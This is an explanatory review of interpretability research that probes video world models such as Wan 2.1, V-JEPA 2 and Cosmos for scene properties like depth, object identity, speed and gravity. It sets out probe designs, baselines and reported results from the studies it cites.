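# Probing video world models for internal state the rendered frames do not show

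## What a video world model computes and what a probe reads from it

A video world model is a neural network that learns from video to predict or generate how a scene continues. Some models do this in response to an action, such as a robot's movement. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) defines a world model more generally, as a learned system whose internal representations capture enough reusable structure of an environment to support prediction, imagination or planning. Developers present the largest video models as future simulators of the physical world. People usually judge these models by watching the rendered frames, the images a model outputs.

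To generate frames, a video world model computes millions of intermediate values, called activations, that a viewer never sees. Researchers have begun to record these activations and test whether they contain facts about the simulated scene that the frames omit or get wrong. The term "unseen state" refers to such facts, for example an object's speed or its position while it is hidden behind something else. The main tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict one property of the scene.

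### One clip through a diffusion transformer

Most of the generators in this field are latent diffusion transformers. Wan 2.1, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is a convenient example because several probing studies use it. Its technical report, *Wan* (2025), describes the architecture. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) ran the 14-billion-parameter version on simulated clips of 81 frames, a little over three seconds, at 480 by 832 pixels. A clip of that length could show a ball rolling across a floor and disappearing behind a box.

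The clip first enters an autoencoder, which has one network to compress video and another to restore it. Wan's autoencoder compresses the first frame on its own and each later group of four frames together, and it reduces height and width eightfold. The 81 frames become 21 latent frames, each a grid of 60 by 104 positions with 16 numbers at every position, so about 97 million colour values are reduced to about 2.1 million numbers. The diffusion model works only on this compressed code, called the latent. Since most latent frames cover four video frames, a single one already contains some information about motion, which has to be accounted for when measuring what the transformer adds.

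Noise comes next. In the notation of *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025), a paper that builds on Wan, a noised latent is

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε,

where z_0 is the clean latent, ε is random Gaussian noise and t, between 0 and 1, is the noise level. (Wan's own report counts t the other way, so that 1 means clean.) At t = 0.5 clip and noise have equal weight; at t = 0.99 the clip contributes one part in a hundred. In training, the transformer receives z_t, the noise level and a text description, and learns to predict v = z_0 − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. An estimate of the clean latent then follows by arithmetic, because z_t + t v = z_0. At every noise level, therefore, one can compute a provisional version of the finished clip from the model's output.

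The transformer cuts each frame of the noised latent into patches of two by two positions and turns each patch into a token, represented by a vector. The resulting sequence has 1,560 tokens per latent frame and 32,760 for the clip, each covering an area of 16 by 16 pixels. The tokens pass through 40 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens from anywhere in the clip, a second attention step brings in the text, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the vector at one token after one layer, and a single pass through Wan produces about 1.3 million of them. Because attention runs across the whole clip, the activation at a token on the front of the box can depend on frames from before the ball vanished and on frames from after it should have come out.

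To generate a video, the sampler starts with a latent of pure noise and calls the transformer about 50 times, each time moving the latent a short step in the predicted direction. The versions that Kneifl and colleagues studied also receive the first frame as a clean image. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into frames.

### A model without pictures and a model of tokens

Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts vectors instead of rendering frames. To train it, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) cut each video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels spanning two frames and removed some of the blocks. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into vectors. A predictor network takes those vectors, along with markers for the missing positions, and infers the vectors of the missing blocks. The loss is the distance between the inferred vectors and those that a slowly updated copy of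 the encoder computes from the full video. Because the loss does not compare pixels, training does not reward the model for filling in unpredictable detail such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A researcher can also supply only the opening frames and have the predictor infer the rest. As *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) points out, the same distance then measures forecast error. Since the model produces no video, a person overseeing it depends on forecast errors or probes. Joseph and colleagues preferred to probe encoders like this one because a diffusion model spreads its computation over many denoising steps, which makes any one representation harder to analyze.

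The third design treats video as a language model treats text. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes two base models of this type in Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1 family, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. A tokenizer replaces each small block of video with one of 64,000 possible codes, so a short clip becomes a sequence of 12,800 integers. The transformer learns to predict each code from all the codes before it, and generates one code at a time. A decoder converts the codes back to video, with a further diffusion model to repair the blur that such heavy compression can cause. Because an activation in this design depends only on earlier codes, a probe applied while the ball is behind the box gets no information from later frames in which the ball has come out, unlike a probe on Wan. Nvidia's newer *Cosmos 3* (2026) combines autoregressive reasoning with diffusion-based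 generation in a single architecture.

### Linear probes and their scores

Probing began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each of many layers of a network and measured how well it could identify the object in an image from that layer's activations alone. They compared the probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

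For a quantity such as speed, a linear probe computes

ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is an activation, w is a list of weights with one entry for each component of h, and b is a constant. The researcher collects activations from many clips whose true value y is on record and chooses w and b to make the squared errors small. The usual method, ridge regression, adds a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖². It needs one because the components of h far outnumber the clips: Kneifl and colleagues had 200 clips per scenario. They also averaged the activations before fitting, either over all tokens or over those around the object. For categories the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each category. A probe that sorts videos into physically possible and impossible ones is a plausibility probe. A more flexible probe would often score higher, but it might do the work itself and derive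 from the activations a quantity that the network never computed.

The score for quantities is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average true value and the sums run over clips that played no part in the fitting. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. In the rolling-ball clips of Kneifl and colleagues, speeds lie evenly between 3 and 12 centimetres per second, so always answering with the average leaves a typical error of 2.6 centimetres per second. An R² of 0.75 would halve it. The score has no lower limit, and a probe that has latched on to accidents of its training clips can do far worse than 0. For categories the score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Its chance level depends on the mix of cases, and is 50% where possible and impossible videos are equally common.

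To interpret either score, we need to know how well a similar probe does without the trained network. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the standard comparisons for IRIS, a small world model that learned to simulate the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball.

| What the probe had to work with | R² for the ball's horizontal position | R² for the paddle's position |
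|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 |
| IRIS activations | 0.85 | 0.999 |

Shuffling gives each example the label of another. A score clearly above 0 would then indicate a flaw in the procedure, such as frames from the same video appearing in both the training and test sets. Kneifl and colleagues refitted every probe on 50 such shuffles and got a mean R² of −0.056. Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter variant for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their control task, each type of input, such as a word, keeps one random label throughout, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes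 low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have exploited spurious features.

The untrained network is included because random weights alone can improve a probe's accuracy. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network cut their probes' error from 8% to 2%. Only the trained network's improvement over the untrained one can therefore count as learned.

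The input baseline settles most disputes about video models. IRIS's near-perfect probe score for the paddle is not evidence about the network, because a probe on the pixels scores the same. For the ball, IRIS scores higher than the pixels, but most of the gain comes from the component that converts pixels to tokens, which already reaches 0.83. The transformer adds only 0.02. To credit a result to one part of a model, the baseline must therefore use that part's input. For the transformer in Wan, that input is the noised latent together with the clean first frame. Kneifl and colleagues used this pair, averaged over the same tokens as the activations.

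A probe on raw pixels can fail to find a ball that anyone can see on the screen, because the pixels contain the information in a form that a simple probe can't easily use. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, by which a layer can never contain more information about the answer than the layer before it. Later layers can, however, make that information easier to extract. Their example is a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain the same information, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from them. A gain over the input baseline therefore shows that the network has put a property into a more usable form, not that the property was missing from the input. In this field, a property is called decodable when a probe predicts it on held-out examples better than suitable baselines do.

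In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) extended probing from image labels to the state of a board game. They trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello games, written as lists of moves, until its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The training data did not include the board, but small nonlinear probes could recover from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error of 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26% on an untrained network, and always answering "empty" would give an error of 47%. Linear probes had errors above 20% at every layer.

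The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes on the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy. A failed linear probe can thus mean that the network stores a property in terms the researcher did not think of. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game. Both earlier teams also altered the encoded board and saw the predicted moves change to match. They needed this step because a probe shows only that activations correlate with a property, not that the network uses that property.

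### What a viewer cannot see

The ball and the box illustrate three cases of unseen state, and a positive result in one does not imply a positive result in the others.

Speed is the simplest example. As the ball crosses the open floor, each frame shows its position but not its speed. A viewer can estimate the speed by comparing several frames. A probe can test whether the network has also made this comparison and stored the result where a weighted sum of its activations can recover it. A simulator supplies the true speed, so the probe's estimate can be scored against it. Gravity is a similar case, but it is an acceleration, so it has to be estimated from changes in velocity.

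Then the ball rolls behind the box. For perhaps a second, every frame shows the same box and floor, as it would if there were no ball in the scene. A probe can test whether activations from those moments still differ between a scene with a hidden ball and one without, and whether they indicate where the ball is. Tracking the hidden ball requires memory, and a model could compute speed perfectly well and still fail at it.

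In the last case, the model generates the clip itself and the ball never reappears. If nothing could have stopped the ball, the frames are wrong. Either the network lost its record of the ball, or it kept some record that did not reach the pixels. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether video generators encode physical knowledge internally even where their output fails to capture it. This case is the most interesting for anyone overseeing such a model, but it is also the hardest to study, because a generated scene comes with no ground truth about what is behind the box, and the ball might have come to rest there.

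### Where the activations come from

V-JEPA 2 can take a recorded video directly as input, but a diffusion model needs a noised latent. Researchers have obtained this latent in three ways that limit what they can conclude from their results.

Kneifl and colleagues encoded a simulated video, mixed in random noise at one of six levels between t = 0.99 and t = 0.137, ran the transformer once and recorded the activations in its layers. Every label is exact because the simulator stored the ball's position and velocity in each frame. At the highest noise level, a probe on the input finds nothing, so if a probe on the layers succeeds, the network's processing must have contributed. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the model does not pass through these states when it generates its own video. At low noise, the input also contains the rest of the clip, so a probe that locates the hidden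 ball may be relying on later frames in which the ball is visible again. Its success would then demonstrate something much weaker than memory.

Esmati and colleagues object to added noise on the ground that, with a deterministic sampler, each finished video comes from one particular noise sample along one particular path, and random noise takes the state off it. They run the sampler backwards instead. The exact reverse of a sampling step would need the predicted direction at the point one is trying to find, so they use the direction at the point already known:

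z_k ≈ z_{k+1} − Δ · v(z_{k+1}),

where k counts the sampling steps from noise to clip and Δ is the size of a step. A hundred such steps lead from a real video to a noise sample, and running the sampler forwards again restores the video with minor artefacts. The method keeps the labels of real or simulated footage and stays closer to the model's own computation. It has a cost that is easy to miss. If the recovered noise is enough to rebuild the video, it must contain nearly everything about the video in scrambled form. A good score at the noisy end of an inverted path is for this reason weaker evidence that the transformer has inferred something than a good score under heavy random noise.

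Both methods start from footage that the model did not make. Researchers can include impossible events in it, but they choose those errors themselves. Only recordings made while the model generates contain the model's own mistakes. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) used this approach with models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human figure, and recorded activations from every layer at six points along the sampling path for thousands of generated motions. These models output joint coordinates, so researchers can calculate balance or the fall rate of a jump directly. A video generator outputs pixels, so researchers would first have to estimate the motion from the picture, and they could not measure a ball hidden behind a box.

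Ghorbani also points to a difficulty in comparing activations with output. A diffusion model computes its estimate of the finished sample from the activations and the noisy input (and in some models the text as well). If a probe does better on the activations than on that estimate, the information is easier to extract from the activations, but the output may still contain all of it. To claim that a model's activations contain information missing from its frames, researchers have to use equally flexible and equally well tuned probes on both.

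## Reading depth, layout and object identity from activations

Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface at each point of a picture. Frames don't record it directly, but a viewer can usually judge it from perspective, shading and overlapping objects. Researchers looked for depth in image generators before video models, and the image studies are still the clearer test because their probes were much simpler.

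### Depth in an image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, probed the first version of Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that turns a text prompt into a single picture and was trained without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps. A generated scene has no real distances to measure, so they used two other networks to label the finished pictures. MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel, and TRACER marked the pixels of the most conspicuous object. They discarded offensive pictures, visibly corrupted ones and flat ones such as comic art, which left 246 pictures for fitting the probes and 371 for testing them.

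The depth probe and the object probe are

d = Interp(W H) and m = Softmax(Interp(W H)),

where H is the output of one self-attention layer at one denoising step. In the layers with the best depth scores, H is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. For depth, W turns those numbers into a single value per position. For the object mask, it turns them into two scores, one for object and one for background. Interp enlarges the coarse map to the picture's 512 by 512 pixels. The weights are the same at every position and W never combines one position with another, so the probe itself can't apply the rules of perspective or compare the sizes of two objects.

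Chen and colleagues scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 when the predicted mask A matches the label B exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. They scored depth with the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| What the probe had to work with | Object mask (Dice), step 5 | Object mask (Dice), step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
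|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's activations | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder's activations on the same latents | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained network | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The autoencoder row is roughly an input baseline. By the last step, a probe can find most of the object's outline in the autoencoder, so the diffusion network has added only a little information about the outline. It has added far more about depth, which a linear probe can barely find in the autoencoder at any step.

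The scores that drew the most attention came from step 5, when the picture decoded from the latent still looks like noise to a person but the probes predict the finished picture's depth almost as well as they do at the end. In one example, a probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS, applied to the decoded pictures, failed until step 11. This comparison is somewhat uneven because Chen and colleagues decoded the latent with its remaining noise. The model's provisional estimate of the clean picture might have shown the room just as early. The result therefore shows that the network determines the layout early in the process, but not whether its activations reveal the layout before the model's own estimate does. Ghorbani later made that comparison for human motion.

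Chen and colleagues also showed that the activations the probes read help determine the picture. They shifted the mask of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. During the first five steps of generation, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe, with its weights fixed, predicted the shifted mask. They then completed the generation with the same prompt and starting noise. Over 1,855 such runs, the median Dice coefficient between the shifted mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69. The original pictures scored 0.46 against the same shifted masks, because an object and its shifted copy partly overlap. When they shifted the whole depth map instead, the median depth error against the shifted map fell from 1.02 to 0.63. They did not report a control with random changes of equal size, but a random change would be unlikely to move an object to a place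 chosen in advance.

### Layout in video models

When a camera moves, near objects shift across the frame more than distant ones, which gives video a depth cue that a single picture lacks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, measured how much of a scene's three-dimensional layout a probe can recover from models trained on video. They used real footage from CO3Dv2, where the camera circles a single object, and DL3DV, which has larger, cluttered scenes. They took each diffusion model's activations from a single pass over the noised clip, with an empty prompt.

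Their probe is a small transformer. It receives the activations for four frames of a clip, the opening frame and three later ones, and passes them through four blocks. Each block has one attention step within each frame and another across all four. Separate output heads then predict:

- a point map, which gives the position in space of every visible pixel, in coordinates fixed by the first camera;
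- a depth map for each frame;
- the camera's pose, meaning its rotation and movement since the first frame.

The labels came from VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes from ordinary video. Huang and colleagues ran it on all the frames of each clip, which made the labels more accurate than the two collections' own annotations.

Two other models are included for comparison. DINOv2 is an image model, so it processes each frame separately. Fast3R is a specialist model trained to predict point maps from labelled 3D data, including CO3D but not DL3DV. In the table, lower is better for points and depth. The pose score is the share of frame pairs with a correct relative pose, averaged over tolerances from 0 to 30 degrees, so higher is better.

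| Model | CO3Dv2 points | CO3Dv2 depth | CO3Dv2 pose | DL3DV points | DL3DV depth | DL3DV pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
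| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Wan nearly matches the specialist model, Fast3R, on footage Fast3R had trained on and beats it on footage that was new to Fast3R. DINOv2 does reasonably well on depth, for which one frame can provide cues, but badly on points and pose, which require several frames. On a smaller test set, the 14-billion-parameter Wan had 23% lower point error than the 1.3-billion version, but CogVideoX was slightly worse at 5 billion parameters than at 2 billion. The larger Wan had also trained on additional high-quality footage, so size may not explain its lower error.

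In every diffusion model they tested, the best scores came from the middle layers and from a fairly low noise level, though not the lowest. Their explanation is that the last layers specialise in producing the picture, and that denoising is too easy with hardly any noise and too hard with a lot of it. The optimum is different in Veo 3, Google's proprietary video generator, where *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) got its best depth estimates about 80% of the way through the layers, at 30% noise. With a readout of 23 million parameters, the average error on indoor scenes was 7.5% of the true distance, the best result so far from a video model with its weights fixed.

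These readouts are far more powerful than Chen's. For depth, Chen's linear probe on Stable Diffusion had about 1,280 weights and treated every position separately. A probe with attention can find the same table corner in two frames and use its displacement to work out how the camera moved and how far away the table is. Classical software reconstructs scenes this way, and four transformer blocks trained on thousands of clips can learn to approximate the method. A good score can therefore come from the probe's own computation on the activations.

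The DINOv2 row shows how much the probe can do by itself. DINOv2's activations for a single frame can't contain the camera's movement since another frame, so the probe must have computed that movement itself to reach the pose score of 0.508. Only the gap between Wan's scores and DINOv2's counts in Wan's favour, and the gap between video models and DINOv2 is not stable across studies. When King and colleagues used a single attention block to predict camera movement in indoor footage, Veo 3, one of the strongest video generators, had an error of 1.10, and DINOv2, an image model, had an error of 1.08. DINOv2 presumably did as well because the attention block compared the frames itself.

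Huang and colleagues halved the width of their probe to check the effect of its size. Wan's point error on DL3DV rose from 1.051 to 1.317, and the models' ranking did not change. But the narrower probe still has four blocks of attention across frames, so it can do the same reconstruction. Probing an untrained Wan, or the latent that Wan received, would have been a better check.

Two other results from Huang and colleagues suggest that Wan's activations already encode some geometry, rather than only the information a probe needs to compute it. DINOv2's activations match corresponding points across views more accurately than those of the video generators, yet DINOv2 did not do best, which suggests that the probe needed more than point matches. Huang and colleagues also built a full reconstruction network on Wan's activations. With less than a tenth of the training clips, it usually outperformed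 the same design built on DINO features and trained on all of them, probably because it had less left to compute. Geometry is therefore easier to extract from Wan than from an image model, but Huang and colleagues did not show that a linear probe can decode it.

The choice of probe also affects where information appears to be, so a map of the "best layers" depends on both the model and the probe. King and colleagues tried two probes that read Veo 3's activations to identify the action in a clip. The linear probe worked best at about 60% noise and the attention probe at about 30%. The researchers suggest that at lower noise the relevant details are scattered over many positions, so a linear probe, which reads the average over positions, can't pick them out.

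### Whether two pieces belong to one object

Depth and layout don't show which parts of a scene belong to the same object. If a person standing in front of a sofa splits it into two visible patches, a model that represents the scene well should treat both patches as one object. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used photographs to test whether five image models, including Stable Diffusion and DINOv2, do this.

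Zhan and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each of two marked regions, A and B, to get vectors v_A and v_B. A linear classifier then used |v_A − v_B| to predict whether the regions were pieces of one object separated by something in front of it. For questions where the order matters, such as which region is farther away, it used v_A − v_B instead. They chose the best layer and noise level on validation images and then measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability, in percent, that the classifier ranks a random positive pair above a random negative one. Guessing scores 50.

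| Question | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which region is farther away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
| Are they pieces of one object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.4 |

Depth scores are close to perfect, but the task was easy. The classifier only had to compare the average depths of two regions in an indoor photograph, and even the weakest model exceeded 90. The score for identity is considerably lower, and it probably overstates how well the models represent identity. Two pieces of one sofa usually have the same colour and texture, while many of the negative pairs combine dissimilar objects, such as a sofa and a monitor. A classifier that only measures how alike two regions look would therefore get many pairs right. A harder test would use two identical sofas, one of them partly hidden, but the protocol has no such condition.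 Zhan and colleagues suggest that the identity result is weak either because the networks do not model occlusion well or because a linear classifier can't extract the information. Both regions in each pair are visible, so the test measures grouping. Testing memory for an object that is out of sight would require a different experiment.

In video, the corresponding problem is to identify the same physical point in different frames. Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, found that a generator's attention layers solve it as part of their normal operation. In an attention step, the layer computes a query and a key for every token, and information flows most strongly between tokens whose query and key match. The method of Nam and colleagues, DiffTrack, takes the query q at a point p in the first frame and finds the position x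 in frame j whose key k matches it best:

x_j = argmax_x q_1(p) · k_j(x).

The researcher chooses only a layer and a noise level and fits no weights, so the objection to large probes does not apply.

Nam and colleagues recorded the queries and keys of CogVideoX-2B while it generated 100 videos. They used these to match points between frames, and compared the matches with the tracks that CoTracker, a separate tracking program, found in the finished videos. They ranked every combination of layer and denoising step by accuracy, confidence and the strength of attention between frames. The top 20 all came from the same layer, out of 30 in the model. Matching improved over most of the denoising process, then worsened slightly at the end. Confidence alone was misleading because some layers confidently matched each point to the same place in every later frame, whether or not the object had moved.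 These layers responded to position rather than content.

The method also works on real footage. On a standard set of clips with annotated tracks, 46.3% of DiffTrack's estimates were correct, averaged over tolerances from 1 to 16 pixels, compared with 42.1% for DINOv2. A version of the same generator that starts from a given image scored only 16.4%, which Nam and colleagues attribute to extra training that mainly trained it to preserve the first frame. But they scored only visible points. DiffTrack compares each later frame directly with the first and always returns the best match, even if the point is hidden and has no correct match.

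### Readouts from altered inputs

Researchers can also extract depth and object boundaries without a probe, by changing a model's input slightly and comparing its predictions before and after. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) describes a model designed for this purpose. The model receives one complete video frame and small patches covering about 1% of the next frame, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what everything in the scene looks like, so the patches mostly convey how things have moved.

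To find where a point i goes, they add a small coloured mark δ_i to the first frame and compute

|Ψ(x + δ_i, z) − Ψ(x, z)|,

where Ψ is the model, x the first frame and z the visible patches of the second. The difference between the two predictions is greatest at the place to which the marked surface has moved. If it is small everywhere, the surface has probably gone out of view. In one of their examples, a mark just in front of a horse's nose disappears from the prediction because the horse has moved over it.

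To find an object's boundaries, the researchers copy one patch of it to a slightly different position in an otherwise empty second frame. The model usually predicts that the whole object has moved with the patch, so the pixels that move together make up the object. If one object rests on another, a second patch that stays in place can separate them. Estimating depth requires a version of the model that also takes camera movement as input. The researchers specify a small sideways camera movement, let the model predict the next frame and measure how far each part of the picture shifts. Near things shift more, so relative depth is approximately 1 divided by the shift.

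Bear and colleagues illustrated these readouts mainly with example pictures, but later work in the same line measured them. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. It correctly identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. The model received a stereo pair, with the second eye's view in place of the next frame, so it could use the shift between the two images. The single-image depth networks in the comparison had no second view, and a specialised stereo network did better than the model.

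The original method used a model trained to minimise pixel error, which predicts a blurred average when several futures are possible. Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, avoided this with a model that predicts a probability for each possible content of a patch. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of internet video, extracted motion, depth and object segments by altering its inputs, and then continued training with these as additional data. Two samples from such a model differ by chance even without a mark, so *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (2025) compares the predicted probabilities directly, before any sampling. More recent models accept motion as a separate input. The one in *Unified 3D Scene Understanding Through Physical World Modeling* (2026) predicts how the picture would shift under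 a given camera movement, from which depth can be derived. Ψ-0.6, the model behind *FlowBench* (2026), adds language and can predict the motion that a sentence describes before it generates the next image.

All of these models were built for the purpose. Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Point Prompting*, applied the idea to ordinary video diffusion models. They paint a red dot on the first frame, add a moderate amount of noise to the whole clip and let the model regenerate it. The dot then travels with the surface beneath it, and a simple program follows the red pixels. Because a red dot is unlikely in most scenes, the model tends to remove it. To prevent this, they compute the predicted noise twice, from the marked first frame c′ and from the original c, and exaggerate the difference:

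ε̃ = (λ + 1) ε(z_t, c′) − λ ε(z_t, c),

where λ sets the strength of the exaggeration.

Their tracks often survive occlusion, with the dot vanishing behind an obstacle and returning on the right object. This is better evidence of object identity than Zhan's classifier provides, because the model has to put the dot back on a particular object. But it is weak evidence of memory, because the noised clip includes the frames in which the object reappears.

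One clear advantage of altering inputs over probing is that it needs no trained readout, which might itself learn which pixels belong together. If moving one patch makes the model predict that the rest of the object moves too, the model's predictions depend on that grouping. The weakness is that this method measures only the predicted frames or the probabilities behind them. It would miss a fact that the model encodes internally but that never affects its predictions, which a probe could in principle detect.

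### Labels taken from pictures

Whether a probe can find a fact that the rendered frames do not show depends on its labels. Chen and colleagues fitted their probes to depths that MiDaS had estimated from the model's finished picture. Fitting minimizes the difference between the probe's prediction from the activations and the MiDaS estimate, so a perfect probe would reproduce that estimate. Suppose a generator encoded a corridor as ten metres long but drew it so badly that it looked like five. The label would be five metres, and a probe that recovered the ten would score worse than one that predicted five.

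The selection of examples makes it even harder to find cases where the activations and the picture disagree. Chen and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of their pictures that were visibly corrupted, because MiDaS can't give reliable depths for distorted objects. Nam and colleagues also took their labels from the finished videos, which human annotators had picked for the most consistent motion. Both decisions are reasonable for measuring how well a model encodes a scene it draws successfully, but they exclude the failures, where such disagreement is most likely.

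Huang and colleagues had a different reason for not seeing a conflict. Their clips are recordings of real places, and VGGT estimated the layout from the same footage that the video models received, so the labels match the input except where VGGT made mistakes. Zhan and colleagues avoided the errors of a labelling network by using human annotations and, for depth, photographs taken with a depth camera. King and colleagues also used measured distances. But these labels still describe the same real scene that the image shows, so the two can't conflict.

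If a probe fitted on good pictures were applied to a faulty one and gave a different depth from MiDaS, the model might have encoded a layout that it failed to draw. The difference might equally be ordinary probe error, since Chen's probes disagree with MiDaS to some extent even on good pictures. Telling these apart requires a record of the scene that does not come from the picture, which a physics simulator can provide for moving objects.

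## Reading speed, momentum and gravity against simulator records

A physics simulator starts with an object's size, position and velocity, calculates how they change, and draws the frames from the result. Its labels come directly from these values, so they can't contain errors from estimating them from the frames, as MiDaS's depth labels could. Researchers can also set each quantity randomly and independently, so a probe can't predict speed from a ball's size.

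Labels for real footage are much harder to get. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, studied the elasticity of a ball, the viscosity of a liquid and the friction under a sliding object. For real clips, they marked drop and bounce heights by hand in YouTube videos, looked up viscosities in reference tables, and dragged objects across surfaces with a spring dynamometer. This gave them 100 test clips per property, compared with 12,000 from the Genesis simulator. They trained a readout on the activations that simulated clips produced in V-JEPA 2 and in the video diffusion model DynamiCrafter.

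On new simulated clips of the same kind, the predicted elasticity correlated with the true value at 0.89 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.92 for DynamiCrafter. On real clips, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.10. Errors in the hand-made labels explain little of the drop, because a method that tracked the ball and compared its heights still reached 0.87 on the same clips. For friction, extra training on a separate set of real clips raised the correlations from 0.21 to 0.73 and from 0.25 to 0.80, which suggests that the main problem was the readout, not the activations. A probe that scores well on simulated clips may therefore need refitting before it works on real ones.

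### Three scenes, three generators

Kneifl and colleagues also used Genesis. They rendered 200 clips of each of three scenes, varying the colours, sizes and starting conditions:

- Rolling: a ball crosses a floor at constant speed in any direction, under a camera that points straight down.
- Collision: two moving balls hit each other without friction or loss of energy. The probes predict their total momentum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, and the angle between their paths before contact.
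- Projectile: a ball launched in mid-air follows a parabola. Gravity varies from clip to clip between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², about a fiftieth of its strength on Earth, so a model can't succeed by having learned the usual value. The probes predict gravity and the launch angle.

All the balls have the same density. Mass is invisible, so without this rule nobody could work out momentum from the video.

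The three generators were Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion parameters) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). Kneifl and colleagues fitted and tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation within each scene, splitting by clip so that frames from one video never appeared in both the training and test sets. Unless stated otherwise, they averaged the activations only over tokens in a disc around the ball with 1.5 times its radius, and they used the simulator's record to place the disc.

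The table gives R² averaged over ten layers at t = 0.5, where clip and noise have equal weight. The number in brackets is the R² of the input baseline, a probe on the noised latent and the clean first frame over the same disc.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Rolling direction, x component | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
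| Total momentum | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Approach angle | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |

The networks add little for rolling speed, because a probe can already find most of it in the input. They add far more for gravity and the launch angle, where probes on every model score 0.40 to 0.69 higher than probes on the input, even at the lowest noise level. Open-Sora adds nothing for total momentum or the approach angle. Kneifl and colleagues also report scores for the magnitude of momentum, but these are harder to interpret because the magnitude rises with the balls' mass (r = 0.71), and mass is visible as size.

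At t = 0.99, probes on the input fail for every quantity, but probes on Wan and CogVideoX can already recover how the ball rolls. The first frame shows only where the ball starts, so the networks must have extracted its motion from the 1% of the input that still comes from the clip.

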